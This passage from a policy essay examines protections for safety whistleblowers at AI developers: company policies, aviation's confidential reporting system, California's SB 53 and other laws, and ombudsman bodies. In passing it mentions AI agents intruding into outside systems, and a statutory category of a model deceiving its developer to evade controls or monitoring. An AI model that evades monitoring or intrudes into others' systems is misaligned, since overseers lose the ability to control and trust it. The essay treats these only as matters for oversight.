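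A company may also dismiss someone both for a real breach and for their criticism. The best test is whether OpenAI would have dismissed somebody who handled information in the same way but had never criticised its safety work. Its investigators may have the records to answer that, since they questioned other employees about the same leak.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, but such fear would be reasonable. An engineer who sees three outspoken colleagues leave for undisclosed reasons cannot tell which of their actions to avoid, and might decide to avoid all of them.

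### Testing three remedies

Written reasons would have helped the researchers most. Before dismissing them, OpenAI could have given each researcher a private document stating the rule allegedly broken, the conduct at issue and the evidence, with time to reply. The document could have left out any secrets the recipient didn't already know. People accused under the US research misconduct rule get 30 days to comment on a draft report.

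An employer can put a false reason for firing someone in writing, but it can't easily switch to a better one later, which may be why some employers prefer to say little. thezvi notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly which action got him fired, and that this made the company look worse.

Having someone outside the reporting line decide on discipline would address a different weakness, which is that managers may help decide the discipline of people who criticise them. Under OpenAI's policy, misconduct investigators agree on discipline with "the appropriate manager". Korbak wrote that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with the head of safety, but who made the decision is not public. A head of safety understands the work, but is also the person whose decisions a safety researcher is most likely to criticise.

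A developer could require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who had raised a safety concern in the past year. The committee would check the evidence and ask how the company had treated others who did the same thing. People who expected to lose their jobs might file concerns to get this review, but it would delay a justified dismissal by only a week or two, and the company could suspend their access on full pay in the meantime. A more serious limit is that directors are also responsible for the company's secrets and reputation. Still, a review before dismissal would be more useful than a letter afterwards, which was all the three researchers could send to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

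The researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, and OpenAI's November agreements supply some. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and formal conversations must go on record. If an employee who is not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though they can ask OpenAI to approve more people. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

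Rules like these would probably have prevented the argument over Signal, because everyone would have known which channel to use. But they would make the engineer's position worse by ruling out a private conversation. Unless the engineer was already on the approved list, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI about the approach before hearing about the missing 12% in any detail.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic has told staff to share information by default, except in listed categories such as model architecture. This is better for someone with a safety concern than a rule that forbids sharing by default, because the employee needs to check only whether the subject is on the list. A developer could add an approved channel that keeps a record but hides the employee's identity from managers. The record would protect the company's secrets and let an employee accused of leaking show what they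 had told the reviewer.

Organisations also need a way to resolve disputes over the rules. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. The same right would help an employee who thinks a manager is using confidentiality to stop them speaking to a reviewer.

### Aviation's separate system for mistakes

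In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead.

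The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but it is run by NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots and no airline to protect. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others send in reports, and give their names so that analysts can phone them with questions. NASA then returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, date-stamped as proof of filing, and removes identifying details from the report before adding it to its public database. It can warn the FAA about an urgent hazard without naming the reporter.

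The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. Confidentiality is one reason people use it, and limited immunity is another. Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

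- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The system does not cover reports about crimes and accidents. NASA passes these to the relevant authorities along with the reporter's identity, so people cannot hide serious wrongdoing by filing a report.

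Wang says she opened a sensitive e-mail by accident and told the executive within minutes. An AI developer that copied the aviation rule would not punish a first mistake of that kind. Deliberate access would not qualify, and Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing the executive's e-mail. Under the rule, the company would have to decide whether the access was inadvertent, which is a much narrower question than whether it still trusted her. OpenAI promises in its statement to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but staff would know which mistakes qualify if the rule were written down.

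Immunity suits error reports because the person who reports the mistake is also the one who might be penalised for it. The FAA gives up a fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation and gets information it might never have received otherwise. Immunity would make much less sense for an accusation. If an engineer alleges that a colleague knowingly published a false figure, the engineer has done nothing that needs immunity, and giving it to the colleague would excuse the conduct the report was meant to stop. The engineer needs protection from the employer. The FAA's promise would not provide that even in aviation, because it limits only the FAA's own penalties.

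Removing names also makes accusations harder to investigate and to answer. NASA can learn from reports with the names removed that a runway sign confuses pilots, without proving what happened on any particular flight. But an investigator judging an accused colleague needs the names, dates and documents, and the colleague needs enough detail to answer the charge.

A confidential system would work better when the monitoring error was an honest mistake. Someone on the monitor team who realised they had counted only the actions that reached the monitor could report this early, and other developers could check their own figures for the same mistake. Hiding the reporter's identity would be harder than in aviation, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and each monitor may have only one team running it.

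The host would also need permission to receive confidential information. NASA receives reports by agreement with the regulator, but AI companies decide for themselves which outsiders their staff may tell. Unless developers or the law named the host as an approved recipient, an employee who reported an honest mistake to it could be accused of mishandling information, as OpenAI's three researchers were.

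## Reporting to a regulator: what the law requires and protects

AI developers can forbid their staff to share confidential information with most outsiders, but the law can override that ban for reports to the authorities. If the hypothetical engineer works in California and the company has ignored the report about the monitor, the engineer might go to the state's attorney general. Reporting outside the company also makes sense when the person handling a report approved the disputed figure, or when a danger is too urgent to wait for an answer.

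Once the engineer reports to a regulator, they lose control of the report, because the regulator decides whether to investigate and whom to tell. Whether the company may legally punish the engineer depends heavily on who receives the report. The law might protect the engineer for sending a document to the attorney general but allow the company to dismiss them for giving the same document to a journalist or to METR. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI developers, recommends consulting a lawyer first and notes that many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations.

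### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The law's special whistleblower protection is only for a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

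- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this causes death, injury or damage to property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

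An engineer who maintains the monitor probably qualifies, since the monitor is meant to catch the fourth kind, but one on billing software who happens to notice the missing 12% probably doesn't.

A covered employee can make a protected disclosure if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the part of SB 53 that regulates frontier AI. A mistaken belief still qualifies if the employee had reasonable cause for it.

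The first ground is very hard to meet because it requires a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

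The second ground has no such threshold and will often be easier to use. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is also reporting a breach of the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken a promise in it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee doesn't have to raise the problem with the company first. Journalists and outside evaluators are not among these recipients. The developer may not use a contract or policy to block a protected disclosure, and it must tell covered employees about their rights.

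### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large developer must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. A good-faith belief is enough to use this channel. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

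These rules fill some of the gaps in the published company policies. The engineer would get an update every month, and the directors would see both the report and management's answer. But the law doesn't limit how long an investigation may take or give the reporter an appeal, so a company could comply by telling the engineer every month for a year that the report is still under review.

### What each side must prove about retaliation

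If the company dismisses the engineer after a protected disclosure and the engineer sues, the engineer must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

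The second step is demanding because clear and convincing evidence means a high probability. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway, the company would meet the ordinary civil standard but should still lose under SB 53. A company can decline to explain a dismissal to reporters, as OpenAI largely did in October 2026, but it could not meet this burden in court by staying silent.

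The engineer can ask for a temporary court order soon after the dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the developer's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The developer may still discipline the engineer for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

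SB 53 is much less clear about final remedies. It lets a court award legal fees to a successful employee but doesn't mention back pay or damages. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) expected this to cause further litigation and noted that the law still permits arbitration agreements, which can keep a dispute out of open court.

### Whether the law protects too few people

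*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the law had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin called the law's definition of a covered employee unprecedented. It excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and any employee whose work doesn't directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. Those people may be the first to see a problem. For example, contractors could have been the first to notice the missing filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms.

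Employees also have protection outside SB 53. As Kodama and Chen explain, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers every employee in the state who reasonably believes that their employer has broken a state or federal law. They may report this to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. The section also covers employees whose employer only suspects that they have reported or might do so. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights, including for reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself.

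The engineer who works on billing software could therefore report a breach of the safety framework to the attorney general and still have legal protection. However, that engineer would not get the monthly updates or the right to a notice and, more importantly, would not be protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that involves no breach of the law. Contractors gain little from either provision, because both protect employees.

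So the critics are right about contractors and about dangers that are still legal, but less right about breaches of the law. Luskin's article also lists only three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth probably extends the law's coverage to many of the people who monitor AI agents.

### When a danger is not illegal

Most older whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained. That works well for bribery or false accounts, which specific laws already forbid. But no law sets a maximum risk that would settle the engineer's dispute with the head of safety over whether to halt the agents. If the engineer reports the dispute to a government agency, the company could argue that the report disclosed no violation and so isn't protected by law.

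Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face hack and warned a government body. They think it unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Private-sector protections usually apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Federal law has for decades protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only when government employees make them. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read this phrase as requiring a catastrophe, which makes it much broader than the first ground in SB 53.

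Legislators can protect more reports of danger, either by covering them directly or by imposing general safety duties that make a serious danger a breach of the law. SB 53 does some of each. Direct protection is better for the people who report, because an engineer can usually describe a danger more easily than identify the legal duty it breaches. It also produces harder cases, since a judge may have to decide whether an engineer's estimate of the danger was reasonable when experts disagree.

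### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and faster incident reporting.

*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes an alert that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, issued on 17 September without waiting for the act. The alert invited workers with inside knowledge of AI companies to use her office's whistleblower portal, confidentially or anonymously. It named no company or investigation.

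Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists laws that Attorney General James could already use. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers. The federal act could matter when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, although courts would have to decide how it applies to a developer that didn't intend the intrusion. The attorney general's office also has broad civil authority over fraud and privacy.

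The wording of the invitation leaves some doubt about whether it covers dangerous conduct that is legal. Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* quotes the office as seeking reports of "unsafe and illegal conduct that may put New Yorkers at risk", while James, in her own statement, asked about technologies that are violating the law. An engineer worried about an unsafe but lawful decision can still submit a report, but the office might have no power to act on it.

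On 17 November, James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit should help with reports like the engineer's, which take technical knowledge to check. The law firm advised companies to make sure their public claims about AI match their documented practices.

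In New York, protection against retaliation comes from section 740 of the state's Labor Law, not from the reporting portal itself. The section covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports of illegal activity and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The reporter must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, though there are exceptions, such as for an imminent and serious danger. An engineer who goes straight to the portal could therefore lose some protection that California law would have given.

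Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who sees the complete log could catch the false 99% without a whistleblower's report. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects staff who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so they don't need SB 315 for that protection.

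### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Kodama and Chen state that the enforceable protection covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco would probably not be protected.

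For the staff it covers, the Directive sets deadlines that SB 53 leaves open. An employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. National authorities have similar deadlines, but may take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. Staff can report straight to an authority. They can also go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

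The Directive also requires less proof from the reporter at the start than California law does. Once the engineer shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds. In California, the engineer would first have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The Directive also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants.

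The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models, has an online whistleblower tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The Directive's deadlines apply to employers and national authorities but not to EU bodies, so a person who uses the tool cannot rely on those deadlines for a reply from the Office.

The Directive still protects only reports of breaches, but the AI Act imposes broad duties on developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer could therefore argue that letting agents run unwatched for two weeks breaches one of those duties. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for these developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds, even if that person doesn't identify a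 breach. The promise applies only to companies that sign the code, and Meta declined to sign.

### How soon developers must report incidents

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours instead of 15 days.

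The EU code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send further reports at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolution, it must send a final report explaining the root cause and corrective measures.

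SB 53's deadlines probably would not have applied to most of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. Nobody died in the Medicare or Hugging Face intrusions, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. A regulator could argue that some agents had deceived their developer to evade its controls, but it would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits such intrusions better.

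Even when an incident qualifies, the California deadline starts only when the developer discovers it, so it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a victim has no guarantee that anyone will read their report.

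### The federal bill

Senator Grassley and several colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report an "AI security vulnerability", such as a weakness that might let a foreign entity steal AI technology, or an "AI violation". Violations would include breaches of federal law on AI and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The engineer in the dispute over halting the agents would therefore have a good case for protection without having to predict 50 casualties.

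The bill would protect employees who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the back pay owed, which is much clearer than SB 53's remedies. Employees would have six years to file a claim, according to Legal 500. The bill would also stop employers from enforcing agreements, signed before any dispute, that send such claims to private arbitration. It offers no financial reward for reporting.

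*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chair of the committee responsible for it. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress normally passes each year. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The whistleblower bill was still pending in early November.

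The defence bill was no safer a route, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain after Democrats won both chambers. As of early December, neither version had become law. Unpassed bills lapse when the congressional term ends in January, so supporters may have to start again. However, the incoming majorities have promised federal AI legislation.

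A different proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could weaken the state laws. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would require audits twice a year and allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, but for three years it would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but Congress would need to state clearly whether SB 53's survive, because employees can't sensibly rely on a right that their employer might persuade a court to set aside.

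### Which laws cover a false safety claim

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their safety frameworks. The ban covers statements in any form, so it could apply to an interview as well as a risk report.

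SB 53 makes an exception for a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A monitor team that had no reason to suspect missing actions would probably qualify. A team that believed its figure but skipped an obvious check might have acted in good faith but not reasonably. The law can therefore cover careless overclaims that the research misconduct rule excludes.

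The law doesn't expressly require a company to correct an honest statement that later turns out to be false. Once the engineer has proved the gap, the company could hardly repeat the 99% figure in good faith, but it might argue that it made the June statement only once, when it still believed the figure. Legislators could require a correction within a fixed number of days after the company learns of a material error.

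Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and is capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about an investigation and the publicity around it.

The laws compare as follows for an engineer who reports to a government body:

| Law | Who it protects | A danger that breaks no law | A false public safety claim |
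|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Covered only if the risk is catastrophic | Covered if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the safety framework |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Not covered | Covered if it breaks SB 53 or another law |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Covered if substantial and specific | Covered if it breaks a law or creates such a danger |
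| EU Directive and AI Act | Workers under EU law, including contractors and former staff | Covered only if it breaches a general duty in the act | Uncertain, unless it also breaches EU law |
| Federal bill, not passed | Employees, former employees and contractors | Covered if substantial and specific | Covered if it breaks a relevant federal law or hides such a danger |

EU law is uncertain here because the AI Act penalises developers for giving regulators misleading information but has no general ban on misleading the public about safety. The engineer would have a much stronger case if the developer had sent the 99% figure to the AI Office in response to a formal request than if the figure had appeared only in a blog post.

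Older laws can apply when a company uses an overclaim to cheat investors or the government. Legal 500 describes two investment advisers that settled charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over exaggerated claims about their use of AI. If a company defrauds the federal government, a whistleblower can sue under the False Claims Act and receive part of the money recovered. Neither route helps much if the overclaim misled only members of the public, who thought the agents were monitored more closely than they were.

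### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 past whistleblowing cases to work out how a government office could attract useful reports about AI. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields using interviews, news reports and academic sources.

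| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Made their first report inside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their final report outside it | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

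The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one adds every case where the answer was unclear.

The shift from internal to external reporting suggests that many people go to a regulator or journalist because an earlier report failed. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act. A developer that investigates properly and tells the person who raised the concern what it found may therefore keep more concerns inside the company than one that relies on confidentiality rules.

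Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does with awards of 10–30%. They suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are large enough, because whistleblowers may give up very well-paid careers. The 30 cases provide little evidence that rewards work. Money played some part in 27% of them, but only four people reported through a legal process that could have paid them. The recommendation rests mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record.

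Penalties would also have to be much larger than California's for rewards to be effective. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, while Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would have no penalty to share, and needs secure employment more than a reward.

Beri and Baker recommend accepting anonymous reports through a lawyer or a secure online platform. All four people who sought anonymity had it at first, but two later lost it. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, since an employer can say it didn't know who reported. The engineer might do best to stay anonymous to colleagues while keeping dated proof of the report with a lawyer.

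Other recommendations include a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face threats of violence, and enough staff to process reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say its team of 30 to 50 is far too small. New York's new unit could face the same problem on a smaller scale if its portal attracts many complaints about ordinary chatbots.

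The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known, and 73% of the cases took place in the United States. The low figure for anonymity is probably misleading, because a named person makes a better news story. The retaliation figure may be too high, because a dismissal or a death threat attracts attention. Even if the 30 were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, the 17 confirmed cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 73%.

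Beri and Baker's proposed advice service seems especially useful for AI, and its usefulness doesn't depend much on those percentages. They suggest that the whistleblower office could help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe a company has broken a rule. An engineer in California has to work out whether they are a covered employee, whether the danger is catastrophic and which recipients the law allows, possibly without showing the evidence to anyone who could help. A confidential answer before reporting would help that engineer more than a good legal claim after being dismissed.

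## Complaints about the handling: ombudsmen and accountability panels

Suppose the hypothetical engineer reports the monitoring gap inside the company, and the review takes four months. The reviewer confirms that 12% of actions bypass the monitor but concludes that this doesn't matter. The engineer then learns that the reviewer helped design the monitor.

If the engineer thinks the conclusion is wrong, somebody has to look at the evidence again. Appeals do this for NRC staff who lose a technical dispute and for researchers found guilty of misconduct. The complaints about the delay and the conflict of interest, however, are about how the company handled the report. A person who knows nothing about AI monitors can check the dates and find out who designed the monitor. If the engineer is right about the conflict, the natural remedy is a new review by somebody else, even though it may reach the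 same conclusion.

### Two kinds of ombudsman

A classical ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and publishes recommendations. The European Ombudsman does this for the EU's institutions. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), the office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and 492 inquiries, or about one for every seven complaints. In *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of AI*, the office advised the European Commission on using AI in its decision making, but could not order any changes.

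An EU citizen or resident who reports a developer to the European Commission's AI Office and gets no answer could complain to the European Ombudsman about the delay. The Ombudsman has no authority over how a private developer handles a report.

An organisational ombuds works inside a company, university or agency and helps people in private. The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) sets out the profession's four principles: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. To protect independence, the association wants the ombuds to report to the top of the organisation and hold no other post that could compromise the role. The ombuds listens, explains the options and may mediate, but does not investigate or decide who is right. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*, the university's ombuds keep no permanent records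 about visitors and share nothing without permission unless they see an imminent threat of serious harm.

The engineer could use such an office to think through a complaint of bias before making it. But because the office keeps no records, the conversation couldn't be used as evidence later. It probably wouldn't count as a protected disclosure under California's SB 53 either, because an ombuds is not normally one of the recipients the law allows. A developer that sets up an ombuds office should therefore tell staff that talking to the ombuds is not the same as filing a report.

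The confidentiality also has legal limits, since an employer's promise doesn't bind a court. The International Ombuds Association (2026) reports that in February 2026 the American Bar Association urged US states to pass a model law on organisational ombuds. The law would apply only in states that adopt it.

### Germany's research ombudsman committee

Germany has a national committee that mediates disputes over research practice, such as who should be named as an author or who may use a dataset. It dates from 1999 and is funded by the DFG, the country's main research funder. An association has run it since 2025, according to *Grundlagen und Strukturen in Deutschland* (2025) by OeAWI, Austria's research integrity agency.

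Researchers can go to the committee or to an ombudsperson at their own institution. The committee first checks whether the dispute concerns good research practice. If the person who raised it agrees, the committee asks the other side for an account and tries to help the two sides settle. It holds no formal proceedings. If misconduct is suspected, an investigating commission at the university or research institute, or the DFG, has to make the finding.

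OeAWI notes that the committee also doesn't rank above the local ombudspersons. A researcher who thinks a university's ombudsperson was biased can get independent advice from the committee, but the committee can't overturn what the ombudsperson did. The engineer would be in the same position with a similar body, which might persuade the company to appoint a new reviewer, but the company could refuse.

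Local ombuds offices do much of the work. The University of Göttingen's *OGWP Bericht 2025* records 145 contacts with the university's ombuds office in 2025. A contact may be only a question, so the figure measures demand for advice rather than misconduct.

Good scientists don't necessarily know how to mediate, and the German ombuds system trains people to do it. *25 years of experience with the Ombudssystem in Germany* (Hüttemann, Nolte and Sponholz, 2024) describes teaching curricula developed since 2009, DFG workshops on mediation and conflict management since 2012, and a symposium every two or three years. AI developers could share this kind of training without revealing any secrets.

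The committee chose the conflict between confidentiality and publicity as the topic of its February 2026 symposium (Freie Universität Berlin, *Registration for the Ombuds Symposium 2026 open*, 2025). In *Wissenschaftliche Integrität als öffentliches Interesse*, Gärditz (2026) argues that ombuds procedures serve the public's interest in honest science. If that is right, some disputes are unsuitable for private settlement. The engineer and the monitor team can't quietly agree to leave the 99% figure alone, as two researchers could agree on the order of their names, because other people are relying on the figure.

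### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river, whose reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people. After years of protest, the Bank commissioned an outside review, which found in 1992 that the Bank had failed to follow its own policies on resettlement and the environment. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993.

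Campaigners and members of the US Congress used cases like this to press for a permanent complaints body (Bank Information Center, *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*). The Bank's Board created the Inspection Panel that September. The Panel investigates whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether doing so harmed people.

Under the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), the Panel's three members serve a single five-year term and report to the Board, not to management. They may not work for the World Bank Group afterwards, and former staff must wait two years before joining the Panel. These rules remove an obvious reason to go easy on management, the hope of a job. Someone who reviews an internal report at an AI company faces no comparable bar on seeking promotion there.

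A complaint must meet six conditions:

- It comes from at least two people in the borrowing country who share interests and concerns.
- They say that a serious breach of the Bank's policies has harmed them or is likely to.
- They say that management already knows about the problem and has not responded adequately.
- The complaint is not about procurement, meaning the purchase of goods, works and services for the project.
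- The loan is still open or closed less than 15 months ago. A stricter limit applies to projects approved before September 2020.
- The Panel has not already made a recommendation on the same matter, unless there is new evidence.

Complainants don't need to name the policy that the Bank broke, which makes complaining easier than through Anthropic's channel, where staff have to work out whether a problem breaches the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Panel doesn't accept anonymous complaints, but it will hide complainants' names from everyone at the Bank except its mediation service. The engineer would fail the first condition, which requires at least two complainants. This requirement excludes few serious cases at the Bank, because a dam harms whole villages, but in an AI company only one person may know about a gap.

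The process then runs as follows:

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 15 business days | The Panel checks the basic conditions and registers the complaint, rejects it or asks for more information. |
| Management's response | 21 business days | Management states whether it followed the policies and gives evidence. |
| Recommendation | 21 business days | The Panel usually visits the area, confirms that the complaint is eligible and recommends whether to investigate. |
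| Board approval | 10 business days, unless a director asks for a discussion | The Board can question eligibility but does not judge the merits. |
| Offer of mediation | 30 business days | The complainants and the borrower decide whether to negotiate. A full settlement closes the case. |
| Investigation | 6 weeks for a plan, then about 6 months | The Panel reads the files, interviews staff and consults experts. |
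| Action plan | 6 weeks | Management consults those affected and proposes remedies for the Board to approve. |

If nobody chooses mediation and everyone meets these limits, the Board gets the action plan about 57 weeks after the complaint arrives. Mediation can add up to 18 months. The Panel cannot stop or delay the project in the meantime, although it can alert the Board to imminent or irreversible harm. An AI developer could not reasonably leave agents unmonitored for 13 months while a panel worked, so it would need a separate way to contain the danger.

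One of the Panel's procedures would suit AI companies. Before the Board decides on the action plan, complainants may spend two working days reading the investigation report in the Bank's local office. They sign a confidentiality agreement and may not copy anything. The engineer could check a confidential review for errors in the same way, without the document leaving the building.

### Findings without remedies

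The World Bank's Inspection Panel receives few complaints. By its 25th anniversary it had received 128 and was on its 36th investigation, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (Bradlow and Hunter, 2026) puts the total at 186, about projects in 56 countries. The Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports that it received eight new complaints in the 2025 financial year and registered six of them.

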